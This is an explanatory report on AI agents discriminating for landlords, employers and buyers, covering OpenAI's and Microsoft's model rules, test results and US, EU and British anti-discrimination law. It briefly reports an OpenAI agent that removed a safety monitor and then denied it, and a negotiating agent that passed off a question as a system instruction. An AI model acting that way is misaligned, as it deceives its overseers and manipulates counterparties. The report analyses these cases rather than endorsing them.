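Under the October 2025 version, a model should consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting an instruction. If a landlord asks for "someone quiet", the agent has a reason not to read this as "no children". But the rule only applies to interpretation, so it doesn't let the agent disobey a clear instruction just because an applicant would dislike the result.

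OpenAI also tells models to limit side effects, and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. For example, an agent with a backlog of rental applications might draft rejections for the landlord to check instead of sending them itself. This protects applicants from the agent's mistakes, but it does little for those the landlord wants to reject, because rejecting them is then the purpose of the task rather than a side effect.

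The rule most relevant to bargaining forbids high-risk activities, including deception, unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them. So an agent selling a car shouldn't decide for itself to lie about the lowest price it will accept, but its user may be able to authorise that bluff. The user can't authorise a false claim that the car has never crashed, because helping with fraud would break the root-level rule on illicit behaviour. American law draws a similar line between lies about the price a party will accept and lies about the goods.

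OpenAI separately promises not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion" with its models. This might cover a large landlord that used them to turn away thousands of families. But the rest of that sentence is about manipulation and participation in civic life, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had housing in mind.

None of these protections includes enforcement by the model. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, including acting "as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing. OpenAI's staff may report a user to the police after reviewing a case, but only for an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, so housing discrimination would rarely qualify.

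OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this restraint, arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the restraint mainly disadvantages people who can't instruct the agent. When an instruction is harsh but lawful, such as pressing a desperate seller for the lowest possible price, the agent can object politely but should normally respect the user's final decision.

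### What changed in October 2026

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

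These values give an agent more reason to notice a seller's deadline or an applicant's difficulty. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. One protection is now formally weaker. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The practical difference may be small, since users could already authorise many of the same actions.

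Another addition bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent forbidden to reject families therefore can't pass their applications to a second agent that will reject them. OpenAI's list of risks now also has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties. The negotiating agent described earlier, which disguised a question as a system instruction, shows why a developer would worry about this. But an overly suspicious agent might disregard an applicant's honest explanation.

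### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft of rules for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around a rule.

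The human control required by Microsoft's draft code should protect outsiders from some things an agent might do on its own initiative. For instance, an agent that couldn't lawfully open a tenant's records would have to stop, even if it could guess the password. But human control doesn't help an applicant when the person in control wants to discriminate. Preventing that takes a separate limit on what the person may ask for. The behaviour of Microsoft's current models is little evidence of how well the code would work, because Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it published it and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

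### A landlord who wants no children

Suppose a landlord tells an agent to reject all applicants who have children. This would be illegal in most American housing, with exceptions that the next section covers. Where it is illegal, OpenAI requires the agent to refuse, because the rules on illicit behaviour and applicable law both take priority over the landlord's instructions. The agent may explain the legal risk without shaming the landlord for asking, and could offer to compare applicants' rental references instead.

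The agent still has to recognise that the request is illegal, and OpenAI's examples could mislead it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules in the February 2025 version, but that heading doesn't specify which exclusions are unfair. The October 2025 version gives two specific examples, both about an advert for a roommate in Brooklyn. If the user asks to add "no white people", the model should write the advert without those words, but it should include "no parents" if asked.

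Choosing a roommate is different from letting a separate flat, so the second example doesn't approve the landlord's request. A model that generalized too broadly from the example might treat it as approval. The agent also needs to know which country's or state's law applies. OpenAI mentions the locations of the developer and the user as examples of what can matter, but the flat may be somewhere else, as when a landlord in Berlin lets a flat in Ohio.

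It is less clear what the agent owes the families after it refuses. The landlord could still reject all 12 by hand, and the ban on whistleblowing means the agent shouldn't contact the families or a regulator on its own initiative. There is a reasonable case for the ban, because agents make mistakes, and one that misread a joke could accuse an innocent landlord. But the agent may be the only witness, and the families may never find out why they were turned down.

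Suppose one of the families then writes to ask why it was rejected, and the landlord tells the agent to reply that the flat has already gone. That reply would help conceal an illegal rejection, so the rule on illicit behaviour seems to forbid it. The agent could decline to send it and leave the landlord to answer. OpenAI's rules don't clearly require the agent to do more, so the family might still not learn the real reason.

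The landlord could also change the instruction to "reject any household of more than two people". If this comes straight after the original request, the purpose is obvious and the agent should refuse. In a similar pair of examples from OpenAI, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if the user simply asks for it, but not if the user says they are planning to build the bomb.

In a new conversation, the same limit looks like an ordinary rule about crowding. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about someone's intentions to decide whether to refuse. The landlord might therefore get the agent's help by leaving out the reason. The 2026 version adds guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. This could help an agent link the limit to the earlier conversation, but only if the product keeps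 a memory and the landlord uses the same account.

A landlord could also upload the applications and ask for a table sorted by number of children. OpenAI generally lets models classify and reformat material that users supply, even when it is sensitive, but this permission doesn't cover actions. An agent that didn't know the purpose would probably make the table, and the landlord could then quickly reject the applicants with the most children.

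Assuming good intentions makes sense for most questions, since few people who ask about occupancy limits want to exclude children, but it works less well when the agent is about to act on 40 applications. It would be better for the agent to check the instruction's effect. If the limit would remove 10 of the 12 families with children and only 1 of the other 28 applicants, the agent could tell the landlord so before rejecting anyone, and mention that the limit may be illegal. It wouldn't have to ask about motives, and a landlord who hadn't thought about children could raise the limit.

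This would fit OpenAI's newer emphasis on foreseeable consequences, but it would require judgement that a model may not learn from the examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The two-person limit would be a more useful example than another explicit request to discriminate.

### Do models follow the rules?

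*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, notes that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises. OpenAI has since released its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe used AI models to help write 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

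GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The older models were somewhat disadvantaged because OpenAI had changed the rules since training them. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation arises. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on about 77 of the 596 conversations, most of which were simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick it.

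The test has fewer than three conversations per point on average, too few to show how reliably a model obeys any single rule, such as the one on illicit behaviour. It also covers only text. Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI measures agents' behaviour internally with other tests, so outsiders have no comparable score for an agent that can send rejections. There is some reason to expect agents to do worse. Constantin reports that a week before the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

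OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its rules. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The last two problems could appear in a rare case, such as a landlord using an unusual proxy.

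There is much less evidence on whether agents follow instructions to discriminate. The closest results come from *HireWatch* and from Karvonen and Marks, both described earlier, in which telling models to obey the law or avoid discrimination didn't reliably work. Neither these studies nor Guo and Wolfe's test openly ordered an agent to reject a protected group and then checked whether it sent the rejections.

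Such a test would be simple to build. Researchers could give an agent a mock inbox with 40 rental applications and let it reply to them. Some landlords would openly ask it to reject families, and others would ask for a two-person limit. To catch agents that refuse too much, some would give a lawful instruction such as "no smokers". The researchers would count the rejections the agent sent, since an agent could object to the landlord and still carry out the instruction. They could also have a rejected family write back and ask why.

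## Which acts of discrimination by an agent are illegal?

American law prohibits discrimination through separate statutes rather than one general ban. The statutes on jobs, housing and credit mostly bind organisations, while an old statute on race binds nearly everyone. A private person selling a sofa therefore faces far fewer restrictions than an employer or a landlord. Handing the work to software doesn't remove these duties. Several federal agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applies to automated systems just as it does to other practices.

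Some of the statutes cover unintended harm, known as disparate impact, while others require proof of intent. The difference has mattered more since April 2025, because federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. The people harmed can still sue over it in some fields.

| Kind of deal | Federal law | Whom it binds | Protected traits | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
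| Job | Title VII | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | No |
| Job | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employers with 20 or more employees | Age, from 40 upwards | Courts disagree about applicants |
| Job | Americans with Disabilities Act | Employers with 15 or more employees | Disability | No |
| Home | Fair Housing Act | Most landlords, sellers and estate agents | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, familial status | No |
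| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Businesses that regularly lend or arrange credit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Disputed |
| Any contract, including a sale of goods | 42 U.S.C. 1981 | Everyone | Race, including ancestry | Yes |

### Jobs

An employer that tells an agent to reject women breaks Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if its customers prefer men. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, notes that acting on clients' racial preferences is intentional discrimination. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but the exception never applies to race.

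Courts apply a three-step test when the harm is unintended. Suppose an agent marks down cover letters that contain features of African American Vernacular English. A rejected applicant must first show that this particular practice causes a racial disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm. An employer hiring a warehouse packer would probably fail the second step. It would have a better case if it were hiring a copy-editor, though the outcome might depend on whether a short editing test would work as well.

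The first step is awkward with a language model, which may combine hundreds of features of an application in one judgement. Under Title VII, if an applicant shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated, a court may treat the whole process as a single practice, so the applicant could challenge the agent's ranking itself.

Older applicants have weaker protection against unintended harm. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the age statute in 2005, but an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also ruled that only current employees can bring such claims. In the states those courts cover, an applicant rejected by an agent for having too much experience may have no federal claim unless the employer meant to exclude older people.

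The disability statute is stricter. It forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. If an agent penalises any work-history gap of more than a year, a candidate whose gap was due to cancer treatment can challenge the rule. The candidate could also ask for a person to assess the application.

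A shop with six employees falls below all these thresholds, as does a family that uses an agent to find a nanny. The same statutes cover employment but not other contracts for work, so they generally don't protect freelancers. In these cases, only the federal ban on race discrimination in contracts still applies, though many state laws cover smaller employers.

### Homes

Housing law has no minimum business size. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) says the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes and other housing-related activities. Its protected traits include familial status, which mainly means having children under 18 in the household. The landlord in the previous section who wants no tenants with children would therefore usually be breaking the Act.

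The Act has exceptions. Housing reserved for older people may exclude children. An owner who lives in a building with no more than four units is exempt from most of the Act when choosing the other tenants, under what lawyers call the "Mrs Murphy" exemption. Someone who owns up to three single-family houses can also be exempt when letting one without a broker. But neither owner exemption allows a discriminatory advert. If an exempt owner's agent posts "no children" online, the post is illegal, even though the owner may legally turn away families with children. An exempt owner also can't refuse a tenant for being Black, because the separate federal laws on race have no such exemption.

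The owner of a single-family house might lose the exemption by using an AI agent. The exemption applies only if the owner doesn't use a broker or anyone else in the business of selling or renting homes. A person can count as being in that business after acting as an agent in two deals within a year. A general chatbot that drafts a few replies may not count, but a letting agent supplied by a rental platform, which has handled thousands of tenancies, looks much more like a broker. Courts do not appear to have decided this.

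The landlord might instead set the two-person limit from the earlier example, which would turn away most families with children. If the limit is a cover for excluding children, it is disparate treatment, and an earlier message asking the agent to avoid families would be strong evidence of that. If the landlord never thought about children, the families could still claim disparate impact. The landlord would then have to justify the limit, which is easier for a studio flat than for a three-bedroom house.

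Federal law does not ban discrimination against people for having a housing voucher, but some states, including Massachusetts, do. In a state without such a ban, a voucher holder who challenges a tenant score may have to base the claim on the score's effect on a protected group, such as Black renters.

The rules are different for choosing someone to share a home. Fair housing groups in California sued Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the law shielding websites from liability for what users write did not protect the site's own questions and filters. But in 2012 the same court decided that the site had not broken housing law. It interpreted a "dwelling" in the Fair Housing Act as a complete home, not a room in a shared one, partly because any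 other reading would let the government interfere in people's choice of whom to live with. The court accepted that people who share kitchens and bathrooms could have good reasons of safety, modesty or religion for being selective.

An agent in Los Angeles that filters housemates by sex is therefore probably helping its user do something lawful. But the ruling binds federal courts only in the western states, so it doesn't settle OpenAI's example of a roommate advert in Brooklyn. OpenAI's distinction between "no white people" and "no parents" has some legal basis, because the first could also lead to a claim under the laws on race.

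### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers a bank's agent but not a person who lends a cousin $500. It can also cover only part of a purchase. If a car dealer's agent sells cars and arranges loans, and quotes women higher prices and interest rates than men, the Act forbids the higher rates, but no federal anti-discrimination statute forbids the higher prices, because none covers sex discrimination in ordinary retail sales.

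The Act also requires lenders to give rejected borrowers the specific reasons for the decision or tell them that they can ask for those reasons, a right that many job applicants lack. Using an agent built on a language model could make this duty hard to meet, because the reasons the agent writes may not match what influenced its decision, as in the résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks.

### Goods and private bargains

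Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. The Supreme Court has applied it to private individuals as well as companies. It protects white people too, and it covers ancestry, so it could apply to an agent that skips sellers who seem to be Roma. A companion law, section 1982, covers buying and selling property, including items such as bicycles. A person suing under section 1981 must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that they would have got the deal, or better terms, if not for their race.

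For other traits, the law mostly depends on whether the user is a business. The federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels and restaurants but not most shops, and it doesn't prohibit sex discrimination. Some states go further, including California, whose Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments and covers sex, religion and disability as well as race. Someone selling their own car isn't a business establishment, so an agent haggling under the same instructions can break the law when it acts for a dealer but not when it acts for a private seller.

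| The agent deliberately quotes more because the buyer is | Car dealer in California | Private seller in California |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Illegal under federal and state law | Illegal under federal law |
| A woman | Illegal under state law | Probably lawful |
| Christian | Illegal under state law | Probably lawful |

Even when the private seller breaks the law, a claim is unlikely because the buyer would have to learn that someone else got a lower quote and prove that race was the reason. A person who sells one car leaves no pattern of the kind that a dealer's records might show across hundreds of customers.

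These laws mainly address businesses that refuse customers, whereas a shopping agent may refuse a business on a customer's behalf. Section 1981 has no exception for buyers, but a court might hesitate to tell shoppers whom to buy from, and lawsuits against shoppers are very rare.

Good motives offer little legal protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women, finding that it probably violated section 1981. A company that told its purchasing agent to deal only with Black-owned suppliers would therefore be taking a real legal risk, though a private shopper with the same preference faces little risk in practice. The woman who will collect a sofa only from female sellers breaks no federal law, because section 1981 does not cover sex.

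### Is a biased model intentional discrimination?

Most of the bias in the experiments described earlier came from models whose users had not asked for it. Suppose an employer gives its agent a neutral instruction, and the agent rejects an applicant called Lakisha but would have accepted the same application from Emily. If this counts as disparate treatment, Lakisha doesn't need a disparate-impact claim.

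Her best argument rests on the words of Title VII, which forbids rejecting someone "because of" race. The Office of Legal Counsel itself cites a case in which the Supreme Court read those words to require only that the trait made the difference. A paired audit of names tests something very close to this. The Court has also held that an openly discriminatory policy is disparate treatment even if the employer has no ill will.

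The employer would reply that it had no such policy and didn't know what its software was doing. Courts usually ask why the decision-maker acted, and an employer that is unaware of a bias can hardly have acted on it. The employer could also argue that a name is not the same as race.

No American appeals court appears to have settled the question of intent for language models. An employer's claim that it didn't intend to discriminate gets weaker if it keeps using the agent after seeing an audit that shows applicants' names affect the results. That knowledge doesn't prove intent, but a jury could infer intent from it.

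White and male applicants can make the same argument, which matters because many recent models favoured Black and female candidates. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection from disparate treatment as anyone else.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, ordering federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. That September HUD announced that it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In December 2025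 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The rules have changed most clearly in credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, effective 21 July, that deletes the "effects test", wording that had been in its credit regulation since 1977. The bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

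In housing, the main change is HUD's January 2026 proposal to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the subject to the courts. It was still only a proposal when HUD last wrote about it in August. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that HUD did not call disparate impact claims invalid. HUD could hardly have done so, because the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the claims will survive but become harder to bring without a settled test.

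For jobs, the important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's memo of 9 June 2026. It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The argument is that nearly every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race, which amounts to the government pushing them to discriminate. To avoid this, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

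1. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
2. The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
3. The applicant must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

The first limit would protect most hiring agents. An employer whose agent marks down a dialect could defend the practice by pointing to any plausible link to the job, such as writing emails to customers. The third limit might be easier to meet with software than with human recruiters, because an expert can run the same applications through the agent again with different instructions and compare the shortlists. But applicants would first need access to the system, and they would usually have to sue to get it.

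The dilemma the memo describes is real. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination. An employer that keeps adjusting its agent until the shortlist has a particular racial mix could face the same complaint.

The memo's reading of Title VII is less persuasive. In *Griggs*, the case about the power company's diploma rule, the company lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The memo responds that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply their motives. Congress then wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. It is also a stretch to read "necessity" to mean only "helpful".

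The DOJ memo may discourage employers from looking for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the memo complicates decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools. An employer that hides names so that the agent can't react to them faces less legal risk than one that aims for a quota. But the memo treats even neutral changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so the employer would benefit from recording why it made the change.

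The EEOC has begun to act on this view. On 28 October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should use arrest and conviction records. It also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the plan as under review at the White House.

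### What private plaintiffs can still claim

A federal agency can stop bringing cases under a statute but can't repeal it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the June memo is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Private claims under Title VII remain available unless courts decide otherwise, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers.

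A rejected job applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then sue even if the agency declines to help. Without the agency, the applicant has to pay for lawyers and statistical experts, or find others to share the cost. An applicant who wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can receive back pay or a court order to change the practice, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. This gives applicants another reason to argue that using a biased model is intentional discrimination.

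Tenants are in a stronger position because they can sue under the Fair Housing Act without going to HUD first, and because the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* allows claims over policies that have a discriminatory effect, even if the landlord didn't intend it. But tenants must show that the landlord's policy caused the statistical gap, not just that the gap exists.

Borrowers face the most uncertainty. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, and lenders can now cite the CFPB's rule against such claims. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so borrowers can still argue that the CFPB is wrong.

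Private lawsuits cannot replace the enforcement lost in the retreat against organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could sue under Title VI, the statute that covers these organisations, only for intentional discrimination, so only the agencies could enforce the rules on unintended effects.

State law is the other main route. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which maintains that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and that the president can't rewrite them by executive order. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, New York and New Jersey have recently added the disparate-impact standard to their own laws or rules. Employers may argue that the memo's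 constitutional objections apply to state laws too. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* questions how receptive courts will be to that argument, and adds that the president has asked the U.S. attorney general whether federal law overrides such state laws.

### Colorado and Illinois

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to start on 1 January 2027, so neither version imposes any duties in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law.

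Colorado's replacement AI law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law could therefore cover an agent that screens tenants, but not one that negotiates the price of a bicycle. It requires transparency and documentation and gives the people affected certain rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the original duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that it no longer requires impact assessments. A rejected tenant may therefore learn more about the decision but would still have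 to use ordinary civil rights law to challenge it as discriminatory.

HB 3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating since 1 January 2026. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. Employers must tell applicants and employees that they are using AI, and people can bring their own claims. The National Law Review contrasts this with a Texas law that took effect on the same day and forbids only AI systems built or used with intent to discriminate. If a recruiter's agent unintentionally favours one group, the recruiter could be liable under the Illinois law but not under the Texas one.

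The Illinois law covers only employment. A landlord in Chicago who uses the same model to choose tenants has to follow the state's general housing rules instead.

### The European Union

Discrimination can be illegal under EU law even if it is unintentional. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and it is illegal unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. These definitions come from directives, which each member state must turn into national law.

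Protection is broadest at work, where EU directives cover sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only race or ethnic origin (Directive 2000/43) and sex (Directive 2004/113). Member states have never agreed on a 2008 proposal to add the other traits, though many have gone further in their national laws.

Both directives on goods and services apply to what is "available to the public", which includes housing under the race directive. The sex directive also excludes transactions within private and family life. A shop's sales agent is clearly covered. It is less certain whether a private seller who advertises a car online has made it "available to the public", and national laws differ.

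A Bulgarian case shows how EU law can deal with a proxy for race. In a mainly Roma district, an electricity company placed its meters about six metres up, where people could hardly read them. Elsewhere it placed them at an ordinary height. The company said it was preventing tampering. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained, and in 2015 the EU's highest court held that she could rely on the race directive because the measure harmed her along with her neighbours. A shop's agent that charged more in a Roma neighbourhood could raise the same issue, even if it knew nothing about any customer's ethnicity.

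The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Companies that supply these systems will have to check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems will have to tell people when one is involved in decisions about them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them until 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

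Choosing private tenants is not itself on the Act's high-risk list, though a tool that scores an applicant's creditworthiness may be. Ordinary haggling is not on the list either. The Act's duties for users also do not apply to personal, non-professional activity, so a family looking for a lodger will not have to follow them.

### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010 gathers most British discrimination law into one statute. It protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation, although not all nine apply to every kind of deal. It binds employers of any size and anyone who provides goods or services to the public. A car dealer whose agent quotes women higher prices violates the Act. A person selling their own car to a stranger is probably not providing a service to the public, so the Act probably has the same gap for private individuals.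 Unlike section 1981, it has no general rule against race discrimination in private contracts.

British courts are less concerned with motive than American ones. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against a council that let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the court found direct sex discrimination because the man would have got in free if he had been a woman. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agent that changes its answer with the applicant's sex, whatever its user intended.

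Landlords have some exemptions. An owner who lives in a small property and shares part of it with the tenant may discriminate on most grounds when choosing one, but not by race. An owner who lets or sells their own home privately has a similar exemption, but loses it by advertising or using an estate agent. An owner who tells an AI agent to find a tenant could lose this exemption without noticing if the agent posts an advert.

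Having children isn't a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, but since May 2026 the Renters' Rights Act 2025 has forbidden landlords in England to turn away tenants because they have children or receive benefits. The ban covers ordinary private tenancies but not lodgers. A landlord in Leeds who tells an agent to reject families therefore breaks the law when letting a separate flat, but not when choosing a lodger for the spare room.

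## Who is liable when an agent discriminates?

The organisation that uses an AI agent is usually the easiest to hold responsible, because it still has the duties described in the previous section. American trial courts have also let applicants sue the company that supplies the tool, though no such case against an AI hiring vendor appears to have reached a verdict. For most people the bigger obstacle is proof, since someone the agent turned away can't see how it treated anybody else.

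### The employer, landlord or buyer

Agency law holds a principal liable for what an agent does with the principal's authority. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if nobody told them to. The Supreme Court applied these ordinary rules to housing discrimination in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A property company can therefore be liable when its letting agent turns away a Black couple, even if its directors never asked for this and would have objected.

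An AI agent fits these rules badly because it isn't a legal person, and nobody can sue it or collect money from it. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That generally makes it harder for users to escape liability, because what people do with a tool is their own act. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view after Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

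Intent complicates liability. When a recruiter rejects someone for being Black, the law can treat the recruiter's motive as the company's, but software has no motive to attribute to anyone. That matters little in a disparate-impact claim, which doesn't require intent, but section 1981, the main federal protection in private sales, does require it. Suppose a buyer asks only for a cheap car, and the agent offers less to sellers with names associated with Black people. The buyer didn't intend this, and the agent's vendor may not have known about it, so the seller might have nobody to sue. If a human broker had deliberately done the same thing, both the broker and the buyer could have faced a claim.

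According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 provides that an employer's use of automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, which seems too strong, because an employer only needs a defence once the applicant has made out a claim. If the claim requires intent, the applicant presumably still has to prove that somebody intended to discriminate.

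Buying the tool from a vendor doesn't protect an employer from liability either. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warns employers to check vendors' products even when the vendors advertise them as free of bias, because the EEOC holds employers liable for vendors' mistakes. A contract may let the employer recover its losses from the vendor afterwards, but it doesn't remove the employer's liability.

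### When the vendor is the employer's "agent"

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday fell within the employment statutes, but she let Mobley amend it (Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

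The second attempt partly succeeded. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which Lin issued in July, held that a company can be such an agent, and liable in its own right, if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The agent here is Workday the company, not its software. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating to an automated system from delegating to a person.

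Lin tested the point with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. Lin reasoned that if the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

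She also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision itself, so the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent. The company whose email service carries the rejections isn't its agent either. Workday differed because its software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

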